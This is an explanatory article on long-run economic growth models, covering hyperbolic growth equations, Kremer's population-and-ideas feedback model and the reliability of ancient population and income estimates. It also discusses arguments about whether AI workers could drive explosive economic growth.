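# Fitting explosive-growth and takeoff models to historical economic data

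## Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and the question about AI

Long-run growth models are equations that describe how the world economy changes in size over centuries and millennia. Researchers fit them to estimates of past population and output, and some extend the fitted curve into the future. The estimates show growth speeding up as the economy got larger, and the simplest equation with that property reaches infinity at a finite date, often within this century. The models are also used in the debate over whether artificial intelligence (AI) that can do the work of people would make growth accelerate again, to rates far above any in the record of world output.

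Gross world product (GWP), the usual measure of the world economy's size, is the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services produced in a year. It equals population times average income, so doubling either one doubles GWP. The growth rate is the percentage by which GWP rises in a year. The doubling time is how long GWP takes to double at a given growth rate. It is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, or 70 years at 1% and about 23 years at 3%. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), a summary of research for the funder Open Philanthropy, cites estimates that ten thousand years ago GWP doubled around every 3,000 years, a growth rate of about 0.02% a year. GWP now doubles every 20 to 30 years.

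### Inputs, technology and ideas

Economists describe how an economy makes its output with a production function, a formula that takes in the quantities of the inputs and gives the quantity of output. A common version, with illustrative weights from Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is

Y = A · K^0.3 · P^0.3 · H^0.3 · R^0.1

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), P is people, H is human capital (skills and education) and R is natural resources. The exponent on each input is called its share. Capital's share is 0.3, so 1% more capital gives about 0.3% more output. It is called a share because in a perfectly competitive market the owners of capital would also receive 30% of all income. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of the inputs do not explain, and is the usual measure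 of technology.

The four shares add up to 1, so doubling all four inputs doubles output. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%, because the new machines have no new workers to run them.

Now suppose that natural resources cannot increase, which is roughly true of land. Doubling people, capital and skills then raises output by 87%, so technology has to improve by about 7% over the same period for output to double. If technology improves by more than that, output grows faster than the inputs, which leaves proportionally more to reinvest. If it improves by less, each round of reinvestment raises output by a smaller percentage. Much of the dispute over explosive growth is about whether technology improves fast enough to make up for the inputs that cannot increase.

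Ideas have a large advantage in production because they are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A tool is a rival good, since only one person can use it at a time. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, illustrates the effect on production with a firm that makes disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design. If it had also doubled the engineering to 20,000 hours, and this had produced a 30-megabyte design, the two factories would make 200,000 of the larger drives a year. Twice the inputs would then yield three times the original storage.

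Jones (2019) states the general result in *Paul Romer*. Let F(A, X) be the output from a stock of ideas A and a collection of rival inputs X. Copying every factory and worker doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2·F(A, X), because the copies can use the same ideas. If more knowledge is at all useful, doubling the ideas as well must more than double output, so F(2A, 2X) > 2·F(A, X). These increasing returns follow from the non-rivalry of ideas alone, without assuming that ideas are plentiful or easy to find.

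The argument is too general to determine how much effort the next idea will take or who will make that effort. In Romer's own model, growth depends on the stock of human capital, and a large population is not enough to produce growth. Ideas can also get lost, as the Roman recipe for concrete did, and patents restrict their use.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses a small example to show how increasing returns make growth accelerate. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital and technology, and makes one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to add one unit to each. Inputs and technology have both doubled, so output is 2 × 2 = 4. With four times the output, it can add four units to each in the next generation, taking them from 2 to 6, and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36. Output grows by a factor of 4 in the first generation and 9 in the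 second. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have doubled every generation, from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8.

Most textbook models do not behave like this because of how they treat labour and technology. In the standard model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, both grow at fixed rates that are "exogenous", meaning they are set outside the model and nothing in the economy can speed them up, so the economy settles into steady growth. As Roodman points out, the modeller has built that steadiness in. Solow assumed it because income per person in the industrial countries had grown at a fairly stable rate for a century. But the assumption does not explain where technology comes from, which is most of what a model of growth over ten thousand years needs to explain.

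### The two equations

Write y for the size of the economy and y' for the amount it adds per year. Exponential growth is

y' = s·y

Dividing both sides by y gives a constant growth rate, s. An economy on this path grows without limit, but its output is finite at every date.

Hyperbolic growth needs one more parameter:

y' = s·y^(1+B)

The growth rate is now s·y^B, which rises with y when B is positive. The exponent B is the scale effect. If B is zero, the equation is the exponential one again. When the economy doubles in size, its growth rate doubles if B is 1 and rises by 46% if B is 0.55.

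In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to world population and used it to predict, tongue in cheek, a doomsday in November 2026. One reason they gave for preferring it to exponential growth was that it accounts for interaction between people. Two populations that each grow at 1% without any contact still grow at 1% when counted together, so exponential growth requires no interaction. But real people copy one another's inventions. Under the hyperbolic equation with B = 1, the growth rate doubles when two equal populations come into contact and behave as one.

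The equation has an exact solution. Divide both sides by y^(1+B) and integrate from a starting size y₀ at time zero:

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero at a definite time, T = y₀^(−B) / (s·B). As y^(−B) goes to zero, y itself goes to infinity. T is the singularity date. In terms of T the solution is

y = [s·B·(T − t)]^(−1/B)

and putting this into the growth rate, s·y^B, gives

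growth rate = 1 / (B × years left before T)

The constant s has cancelled. Anyone who knows B and the number of years left can read off the growth rate, whatever the size of the economy or the units it comes in. With B = 1 the path looks like this:

| Years before the singularity date | Growth rate per year | Size of the economy (first row = 1) | Years until it next doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | 1 | 100 |
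| 100 | 1% | 2 | 50 |
| 50 | 2% | 4 | 25 |
| 10 | 10% | 20 | 5 |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 200 years. The path looks ordinary for most of that time, with the growth rate rising only from 0.5% to 2% over the first 150 years.

With B = 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate for GWP, growth 50 years before the date is 3.6% instead of 2%. Growth is faster despite the weaker scale effect because the comparison holds the date fixed, and an economy with weaker feedback must already be growing faster to arrive on time. If the growth rate is held fixed instead, a weaker scale effect means a later date. An economy growing at 3% has 33 years left if B is 1, and 61 years if B is 0.55. Disagreements about B can therefore move the date by decades.

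The formula is also useful for checking published claims. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, a page from a research group that studies the future of AI, says growth rates rise "roughly linearly" with the size of the economy, which would suggest a B near 1. However, its figures for the returns to scale correspond to a B between 0.5 and 0.75, and its statement that an economy growing at 1% would diverge after about 200 years corresponds to a B of 0.5.

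Nobody expects output to become infinite. Roodman observes that the equation's calculus treats innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly, whereas real inventions take time to adopt, and any such delay is enough to rule out infinite output. Growth could still be very fast. With B = 0.55, the curve's growth rate passes 30% a year about six years before the singularity date, while output is still finite.

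### What counts as explosive growth

Davidson uses the customary threshold for explosive growth, GWP growth of 30% a year, which would double the world economy every two to three years. Actual growth is about a tenth of that. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

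*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, tightens the definition by requiring GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. The change matters when output is recovering from a disaster. If a war cut world output from 100 to 60 and it recovered to 81 the next year, growth in that year would be 35%, but output would still be below its prewar level.

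Davidson illustrates the scale with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the pace. Some economists expect much slower growth. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) compare the 30% scenario with the view of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who thinks AI will add less than 2% to US output over a decade. At 30% a year, output would be almost fourteen times as large after ten years. A gap that wide suggests a disagreement about what kind of process growth is, as well as about how capable AI will be.

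### The argument in four steps

The case for explosive growth that draws on history, which Davidson sets out most plainly, has four steps:

1. Growth accelerated as the world economy got larger.
2. A feedback between people and ideas caused the acceleration.
3. The feedback broke when births stopped following output.
4. AI workers could restore it.

In the feedback, people think of better ways to farm, the extra food supports more people, and the larger population thinks of the next improvements sooner. Davidson illustrates this with a world in which every hundred new ideas allow the population to double. The first hundred ideas take 3,000 years, but as the population grows, the next hundred take 1,000 years and the hundred after that take 300. He acknowledges that most papers on long-run growth instead describe a one-off change around the industrial revolution that raised the growth rate.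 If they are right, history gives less reason to expect AI to raise it again.

Davidson dates the break to around 1880, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose. New ideas then raised incomes without increasing the population. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate since about 1900, as one would expect if population had been driving the acceleration.

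AI matters here because it might be a kind of worker whose numbers can grow with output. If AI systems could do research as well as people do, their ideas would yield better chips, better software and more wealth to spend on computers, which would mean more AI systems and so more ideas. The condition is demanding, because AI would have to replace people in nearly all the work of finding ideas and putting them to use, and any essential task that still needed a human could hold up the rest. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a more recent World Commerce Review column linked to a 2026 paper, starts from a weaker assumption, that AI can do 20% of the tasks workers used to do in each sector, including research. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at 10% or more, with a central estimate of about 25% that he called unstable, and he thought growth was more likely to stagnate.

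A curve fitted to past output can directly test only the first step, that growth rose with scale. It cannot show whether the scale that mattered for producing ideas was that of the economy or the population. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so output and population rose together and the same curve fits either case. AI Impacts leaves that question open. Once families began having fewer children, growth should have kept accelerating if the size of the economy mattered, but stopped accelerating if the number of people did. No historical series includes an economy with AI workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives the need to extrapolate beyond the conditions in which the models have been seen to work as one reason to doubt any confident forecast of explosive growth.

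## Where estimates of ancient population and output come from

For most of the period that the growth models cover, nobody recorded population or average income. Most countries held their first modern census in the nineteenth century or later. Earlier figures are reconstructions, and some of them use the same theories of growth that the models are supposed to test.

### Population before censuses

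Newberry's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes three ways to estimate an ancient population. Geneticists can date mutations found in living people and infer when the population rose or fell. Archaeologists can compare how many bones, tools and pots survive from different periods. Neither method is yet good enough to give world totals over many millennia, so all the series in use rely on the third method, which Newberry calls educated guesswork.

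The oldest figures come from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey in *Scientific American*. He put the human population at 125,000 in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. He calculated the 300,000 BCE figure by assuming that people lived on 85 million square kilometres of land at a density of 0.012 per square kilometre. Hanson (2000) dismissed Deevey's numbers as "forty year old speculations" and preferred newer ones, including a figure of 0.5 million that Kenneth Weiss had published in 1984. But Weiss had used the same kind of calculation, and Roodman noticed that Weiss's area and density multiply to 9.65 million. Roodman kept Deevey's figures because nobody had clearly improved on them.

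The usual source for population estimates from 10,000 BCE onwards is the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. They acknowledged that they had little evidence. For Burma they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet their estimates start in 400 BCE. They had no useful early figures for Afghanistan, so they assumed its population was half of Iran's in every year before 1900. They based their world total for the period before 10,000 BCE partly on the population density of modern gorillas.

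Where records ran out, McEvedy and Jones often asked how many people an economy of a given kind could support. Anyone who uses their population estimates as a stand-in for output is therefore partly measuring McEvedy and Jones's opinion of the economy. They also defended their total for the year 1, which was about 100 million below the accepted total for 1000, on the ground that it fitted the exponentially rising curve that, in their view, everyone agreed on. Other demographers saw no such rise. In a U.S. Census Bureau table of rival estimates, Jean-Noël Biraben has 255 million people in the year 1 and 254 million in 1000, while McEvedy and Jones have 170 million and 265 million.

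### One atlas, many datasets

Later compilers mostly started from these numbers. The economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 paper was the first to fit a growth model to a million years of population estimates, used Deevey's figures for the earliest dates and McEvedy and Jones's for 10,000 BCE to 1900. Angus Maddison, the main source for historical incomes, used the atlas to fill gaps after 1500 and relied heavily on it for earlier dates.

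HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, is a Dutch project that maps past land use for climate modellers. Its population figures before 1950 come largely from McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and a book by Massimo Livi-Bacci (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017, *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*). Livi-Bacci appears to have copied Biraben, who said he had collated published figures, drawn a curve through them and extended it into the past. Our World in Data, where many readers first see these numbers, uses HYDE for years before 1800.

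When several of these sources agree, their figures may have been copied from one source to another. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, plotted eight population series together and found that nearly all of them were close. He added that this did not mean they were correct, "just that they are the same". For 4000, 3000, 2000, 1000 and 500 BCE, the Census Bureau's table has only one estimate per date, and it matches the figure Kremer took from the atlas.

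The consensus on more recent centuries has a similar history. Caldwell and Schindlmayr, in *Historical Population Estimates*, trace the accepted totals since 1650 largely to Walter Willcox, who wanted to show that European expansion had raised population around the world. They think this made him too ready to accept estimates with little basis. They doubt that anyone will establish reliable figures for dates before the eighteenth century.

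Nor do the datasets agree as well as their shared ancestry suggests. Newberry describes HYDE as essentially identical to McEvedy and Jones apart from its modern data and some regional additions. The published world totals, in millions, are further apart than that:

| Year | Kremer | HYDE 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 4.4 |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 19 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 232 |
| 1000 | 265 | 323 |
| 1500 | 425 | 503 |
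| 1700 | 610 | 592 |

The difference at 5000 BCE matters most for a growth model. In Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.0045% a year between 10,000 and 5000 BCE and by 0.07% a year over the next five thousand years, so the growth rate rose sixteenfold. In HYDE's figures, the two rates are 0.03% and 0.05%, so the growth rate less than doubled. The two datasets therefore suggest very different values of the scale effect, B, even though they draw on many of the same earlier estimates.

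HYDE is now at version 3.5, released in June 2025 (Klein Goldewijk, 2025, *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*). According to the Dutch Colonial Environmental History Network's *Datasets* page, the versions since 2023 include radiocarbon dates for the start of farming in Eurasia. These dates are new physical evidence of when farming reached a place, but they don't show how many farmers lived there.

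### What the error ranges do to a growth rate

Klein Goldewijk and colleagues attach error ranges to their population totals: ±1% for 2000, ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±95% for 10,000 BCE. The range in their abstract for 10,000 BCE, from under 10,000 people to 8.9 million, is closer to ±100%, the figure Roodman uses. They based the ranges partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on their judgement, and they don't state how likely the true totals are to fall within them.

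Take growth between the year 1 and 1700. The central totals are 232 million and 592 million, which means growth of 0.055% a year. The slowest growth that the ranges allow starts from 406 million and ends at 444 million, or 0.005% a year. The fastest starts from 58 million and ends at 740 million, or 0.15%. The highest rate is therefore nearly thirty times the lowest. The same arithmetic for the periods on either side gives:

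| Period | Central growth rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.040% | 0.019% | 0.075% |
| 1 CE to 1700 | 0.055% | 0.005% | 0.15% |
| 1700 to 2015 | 0.80% | 0.72% | 0.89% |

Growth accelerated after 1700 under any combination of these errors, since even the lowest modern rate is almost five times the highest earlier one. But the ranges do not show whether population grew faster in the 1,700 years after the year 1 than in the ten thousand years before it. (With an error of 100% for 10,000 BCE, the population could have started near zero, and the first period's growth rate would have no upper limit.) The researcher Ben Garfinkel relies partly on doubts of this kind to argue against fitting one accelerating curve to all of history.

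An error in the estimate for one date also distorts the growth rates on either side of it. If the total for the year 1 is too low, growth before that date looks slower than it was and growth after it looks faster, which would appear as acceleration in a fitted curve.

Roodman gives the most ancient observations about a third of the weight of modern ones to allow for their uncertainty. His rough justification assumes that errors at neighbouring dates are independent. They probably are not, because a compiler who works backwards from a later total carries its error into the earlier figures. Lower weights reduce the influence of bad data, but they do not correct a bias that all the early figures share.

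### Maddison's incomes

The income figures in the series depend mostly on Maddison, who estimated world output for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820, 1870, 1913 and more recent dates. His unit is the 1990 international dollar, which corrects for inflation and for price differences between countries. In the 2010 version of his estimates, average annual income per person was $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500.

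Early figures for income per person are estimates based on assumed growth rates. De Long describes the assumptions that Maddison preferred for 1500 to 1820: no growth in Asia and Africa, 0.1% a year in Latin America and eastern Europe, and 0.2% a year in western Europe. At 0.2%, income per person rises by almost 90% over those 320 years. Before 1500, De Long's version holds income per person constant near subsistence, the least that people can live on. Hanson makes a similar assumption and concludes that reasonable population estimates are enough to produce reasonable output estimates up to about 1500. If he is right, the output series before 1500 is the population series multiplied by a constant.

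The Maddison Project at the University of Groningen continues Maddison's work. Our World in Data's world output series, updated in July 2026, draws on the project's 2023 database and Maddison's own 2010 database. The project has mostly improved the figures for particular countries and regions, which do not easily add up to a world total. When Newberry summed the regions, he got a sharp rise around 1250 followed by a slow decline until 1700, a pattern he attributed to gaps in coverage.

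### De Long's million years

Maddison's estimates go back only to the year 1. To go back further, De Long estimated income before 1820 from population growth. He compared Maddison's figures for world income per person since 1820 with the rate of population growth. Until about the Second World War the two rose together, and each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person.

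De Long then used the relation in reverse, calculating growth rates from Kremer's population figures and inferring incomes from them. This works if, as Thomas Malthus argued, people have larger families or live longer when their income is further above subsistence. The method gives an income of about $340 per person a year for a population that barely grows.

De Long's income figure for the year 1000, for example, is calculated from population growth rates, without any data on wages, harvests or prices in that year. Roodman worked out that De Long had averaged three neighbouring growth rates, a step the paper does not mention. Population grew by 0.091% a year from 900 to 1000, 0.189% from 1000 to 1100 and 0.118% from 1100 to 1200, an average of 0.132%. Multiplying 0.132 by $1,165 gives $154, and adding the $340 gives $494, exactly the income in De Long's table.

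Because of the averaging, the estimate for 1300 includes the fall in population between 1340 and 1400. Deaths from the Black Death, which reached Europe in 1347, therefore lower estimated income in 1300. The estimate for that year is $331, the lowest in the whole million years.

A more basic problem is that De Long takes a relation from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when the world was leaving the Malthusian economy, and applies it to millennia when the world was still in one. Roodman makes this objection and compares De Long's results with estimates that Maddison published later. Maddison has income falling slightly between the years 1 and 1000, then rising by a quarter by 1500. De Long has it rising from $404 to $494 in the first period, then barely changing, to $512. The two sets of estimates differ on which period had more growth, but this is not a conclusive test of De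 Long's method because Maddison could also be wrong.

De Long constructed his data using the link from income to population growth, which is half of the feedback that a growth model is meant to detect. Treating a good fit to his series as evidence for that link would therefore be circular.

De Long also offers an adjustment for new goods. Maddison's method values past output at recent prices, which doesn't account for goods that nobody could buy at any price in 1800, such as antibiotics and telephones. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. In some models, real output is proportional to purchasing power times the number of goods available, so he multiplied the growth in income since 1800 by an extra factor of four. He called this choice somewhat arbitrary and published a second series without the adjustment.

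The adjustment raises estimated growth in world output between 1800 and 2000 from 2.1% to 2.8% a year and leaves growth before 1800 unchanged, so it adds an acceleration around 1800, when the industrial revolution was under way. Roodman leaves the adjustment out because products also improved between 800 and 1800, by an amount nobody can measure. Newberry and AI Impacts also use the unadjusted series. De Long wrote that it was time to update the paper when he reprinted it in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014).

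### Roodman's interpolation

Roodman uses the same population sources but builds incomes differently. He keeps Maddison's values for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onwards, with some newer figures for western Europe, and sets income at $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier. Between those dates, he assumes that the logarithm of income changes in proportion to the logarithm of population, so within each interval every 1% increase in population brings the same percentage change in income.

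Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, population rises from 4 million to 170 million. If income rises from $400 to Maddison's $467 over the same period, then

income elasticity = ln(467/400) / ln(170/4) ≈ 0.04

so 1% more people brings about 0.04% more income. In 1000 BCE, with 50 million people, income is then 400 × (50/4)^0.04, or roughly $444, and world output is about $22 billion. Every number in that last step except the population is an assumption or a consequence of one.

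Roodman defends the rule by arguing that population and income have risen together in the long run. Over shorter periods, the rule can get the direction of the change in income wrong. Historians think that income in Europe rose after the Black Death because the survivors had more land each. In Roodman's series, world income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell. In De Long's unadjusted series, it rises from $331 to $476 over the same century, largely because his averaging includes the later recovery in population.

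The rule also makes income follow the size of the population, so output before the year 1 always grows in step with population, only about 4% faster. A curve fitted to the output figures for that period is therefore almost the same as one fitted to population, and cannot provide a second confirmation. Roodman checks whether his results change when he uses De Long's figures instead. This helps show how much the results depend on the income rule, but both series use the same early population estimates.

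### How many observations are independent

De Long's table has 35 dates before 1700. In his main series, the incomes for all of them come from the population formula, so none is an independent observation. Roodman's method uses Maddison's estimates for four of those dates (the years 1, 1000, 1500 and 1600) and assumptions or interpolation for the rest.

The population estimates are a little better supported. Three of the 35 totals are Deevey's, and the next twelve, from 10,000 to 200 BCE, come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas. The other twenty fall between the years 1 and 1650. Ancient censuses provide some evidence for the first two, the years 1 and 14, and studies of individual countries help with 1500, 1600 and 1650. For the centuries in between, the records are mostly too thin to support a world total. The demographer John Durand graded one well-known set of estimates from A to D. Most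 got a D, meaning they rested on an assumed growth rate, and only the figures for China got better than a C before 1750.

On a generous count, therefore, about five dates before 1700 have substantial population evidence of their own, and at most four have such evidence for income. Treating all 35 dates as separate observations in a regression will make the results look more certain than the evidence supports.

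Better income data exist for a few places. For France, Roodman uses a series built from wages and prices in documents such as the records of work on Chartres Cathedral, with good coverage from 1280. These estimates do not depend on a theory of population, but they cover only one country and begin more than eleven thousand years after the start of the series the models are fitted to.

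## The feedback between population and ideas

The usual explanation for the acceleration draws on two ideas about why larger populations invent more. In *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, Kuznets (1960) reasoned that a larger population has more geniuses, and that everyone can benefit from their discoveries. Boserup (1965) argued that people adopt new farming methods when their population grows too large for the old methods to feed.

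The economist and demographer Ronald Lee combined Boserup's idea with Malthus's in a 1988 model. In the model, more people make technology improve faster, and better technology lets the population grow faster. But extra people lower incomes long before their ideas raise incomes, so Lee thought the benefit would be very hard to detect, even in population swings lasting 500 years.

Growth in Lee's model is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. As Roodman explains, Lee's growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, so each doubling in size adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. If growth is 1% a year during one doubling, then 2%, 3% and 4% during the next three, the doublings take about 70, 35, 23 and 18 years. These times keep shrinking, but their total has no upper limit. Under the hyperbolic equation with B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the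 last, so the total is finite. Whether there is a singularity therefore depends on the exact form of the feedback, which the historical argument alone does not settle.

### Kremer's model

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) adapts Lee's model but drops the idea that necessity drives invention. If necessity did drive invention, people should have put less effort into inventing as their incomes rose, but incomes and the pace of technological change rose together. Kremer instead assumed, like Kuznets, that everyone has some chance of coming up with a useful idea.

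His model starts with a production function in which land is the fixed input:

Y = A · p^(1−ρ) · T^ρ

Here Y is output, A is technology, p is population, T is land and ρ is land's share. The amount of land never changes, so it can be set to 1. Dividing output by population then gives income per person:

income = A / p^ρ

More people means less land each, so income falls as the population grows.

The next assumption comes from Malthus. When income is above subsistence, which we can call c, the population grows, and when income is below it, the population shrinks. Kremer's simple version has this happen instantly, so income always equals c and

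p = (A/c)^(1/ρ)

Population therefore grows 1/ρ times as fast as technology. If land's share is a third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people at the same income. The potato had roughly this effect in Ireland, where the population grew greatly in the century before the Great Famine but living standards did not rise.

The final assumption is about ideas. If each person has the same chance of an idea whatever the size of the population, and each idea improves technology by a given percentage, then

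growth rate of technology = g·p

where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two growth rates together gives

growth rate of population = (g/ρ)·p

This is the hyperbolic equation with a scale effect, B, of 1.

For example, suppose that 100 million people improve technology by 0.02% a year and that land's share is a third. The population then grows by 0.06% a year. At 200 million there are twice as many inventors, so technology improves by 0.04% a year and the population grows by 0.12%. The first doubling takes about 830 years, the second 420 and the third 210. Income per person stays the same throughout.

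Kremer also considers the possibility that poor people invent less, which might explain why some populous countries have produced little research. A rise in population with no change in technology would lower incomes and so could slow invention. With land's share at a third, invention would slow only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. In the model's long run, however, the population grows because technology has already improved, so incomes do not fall.

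B does not have to be exactly 1. In a more general version that Kremer takes from Charles Jones,

B = λ − ρ·(1 − φ)

where λ measures how well research runs in parallel and φ measures how past ideas affect new ones. Both are 1 in the simple model. If each idea instead adds a fixed amount to technology, rather than a fixed percentage, φ is 0 and B falls to about two-thirds. For B to be positive, ideas must return enough to outweigh the fixed supply of land.

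### Does population grow faster when it is larger?

Kremer tested whether population grows faster when it is larger, which it would not do if technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population. He regressed the population growth rate on population for 37 periods between 1 million BCE and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with an increase of 0.524 percentage points in the annual growth rate, and the intercept was close to zero, as his model requires. Population explained 92% of the variation in growth rates.

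The table compares growth at that slope with the growth rates in Kremer's data, each measured from the date shown to the next date in his series.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth at Kremer's slope | Growth in his data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.003% | 0.034% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.026% | 0.139% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
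| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58% | 2.02% |

The line fits fairly closely from the year 1 onwards, but actual growth was more than ten times what it predicts for 5000 BCE and five times what it predicts for 1000 BCE. These errors barely affect the 92% figure because ancient growth rates were so small. One version of the regression suggested a break around 200 BCE. Kremer speculated that the settlement of new land and biological evolution had added to growth before then.

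Kremer then estimated B instead of assuming it was 1. When he gave longer periods more weight, he got 1.03 from the full data and 1.22 (standard error 0.112) from data up to 1960, before the worldwide fall in fertility. His unweighted estimates were 1.43 and 0.907, respectively. He warned against relying too much on any of these estimates, since a wide range of values fitted almost equally well.

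A rough estimate of B from his data depends heavily on the starting date. Between 1000 BCE and 1960, population rose sixtyfold and its growth rate about fifteenfold, which implies a B of 0.65. Starting from the year 1 gives 1.25, and starting from 10,000 BCE gives 0.92. All three values are well above zero, but they would give very different forecasts.

Kremer points out that random errors in the data should make his relationship harder to find, because an underestimate makes a small population appear to grow rapidly. Errors common to the early figures are harder to dismiss. Kremer thought that McEvedy and Jones, if they had any theory in mind, expected population to jump after a major invention and then level off, which would bias their estimates against his model. But they defended their total for the year 1 by appealing to a rising curve, which suggests a bias in his model's favour.

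Roodman objects to how Kremer's method handles chance. A plague early in a 500-year gap between observations leaves fewer inventors for the rest of those years, but Kremer's method adds one random error to the growth rate for the whole period. Kremer's standard errors may therefore measure the uncertainty poorly.

The regression can reject constant exponential growth, but it cannot show that population caused the acceleration. The same pattern could arise if the number of people made no difference and each invention made the next one easier. When land's share is a third, population is proportional to the cube of technology. If technology's growth rate were proportional to the cube of its level, population's growth rate would still be proportional to population, as in Kremer's model.

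Kremer uses recent history to argue against this alternative. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so under this alternative its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but it did not rise nearly that much. Inventions could still have helped one another this much until recently and then stopped, but Kremer thought that unlikely because science had become more systematic.

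### Regions separated by rising seas

A better test would compare societies that could not copy one another's inventions. Comparing modern countries does not work because technology crosses borders. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was richer because it could use inventions from everywhere else.

Kremer used the end of the last ice age as a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several regions. From then until about 1500, the Old World (including sub-Saharan Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island had almost no contact with one another. If the regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors, and their technology should have advanced faster.

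| Region | Land area (thousand km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84,000 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38,000 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7,700 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Flinders Island | 0.7 | none | none |

By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars, followed by Australia, whose people hunted and gathered. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The population of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it.

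If land area had nothing to do with technology, the four inhabited regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ending up in this order. Including Flinders Island lowers the chance to 1 in 120. Unlike the regression, this comparison can separate the effect of population from anything that happened everywhere at once, such as a change in the global climate or a steady rise in human ability.

But there are only five regions, and large landmasses have advantages besides the number of inventors, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and a wider range of climates. The 1 in 24 figure is about chance, so it doesn't rule out these other explanations. Tasmania may also have been more densely populated than Australia, which Kremer attributes to Australia's deserts. If land quality explains that exception, it could explain some of the other differences too.

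Kremer's equation predicts the order of the regions' population densities better than the size of the differences between them. He assumed that every region began with 0.031 people per square kilometre and chose the value of g/ρ that brought the Old World to 4.85 by 1500. The equation then gave 0.034 for Australia and 0.031 for Tasmania, both reasonably close to the estimates in the table. For the Americas it gave 0.056, less than a sixth of the estimate.

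The value of g/ρ he needed was also more than six times the slope in his regression. That value implies that the Old World's population was growing by about 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have reached infinity about 75 years later. In his data, world population grew by 0.25% a year from 1500 to 1600.

Kremer suggests several reasons for the mismatch, including differences in land quality and the very limited contact across the Sahara. When he started with 10 million people worldwide instead of 4 million and treated sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, the predicted density for the Americas rose to about 0.2. The regional comparison is therefore better evidence that population affected technology than that B is exactly 1.

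In Kremer's simple model, technology improves as long as anyone is alive, but a very small population may struggle even to keep the skills it has. The Tasmanians, for example, once made bone tools but lost the ability to do so.

### Institutions, energy and education

Many economic historians would explain the acceleration differently. Secure property rights may have made invention worthwhile, coal may have freed industry from the limits of what the land could grow, or schooling may have made workers more productive. Roodman's survey of earlier models includes one by Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura that relies on the accumulation of human capital. The economy in their model can settle at either a low or a high income, and luck helps determine which. Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti instead emphasise how hard it was for investors in poor economies to spread their risks.

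China is a problem for a theory based only on the number of people. Kremer's data give it 330 million people in 1800, compared with 180 million in Europe, yet the industrial revolution began in Britain. Kremer accepts that institutions may explain most of the differences between countries, and most changes over short periods, but expects these effects to average out over thousands of years. On that view, population helps explain when world growth accelerated, but not why the acceleration began in Britain.

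Defenders of the feedback can also reply that institutions, energy and education depend on population size. An inventor with more potential customers has more to gain from a patent. Large cities can support specialist schools and trades that a village cannot, and a growing population that runs short of firewood has more reason to dig for coal. Population would then still be the underlying cause, acting through institutions, energy and education.

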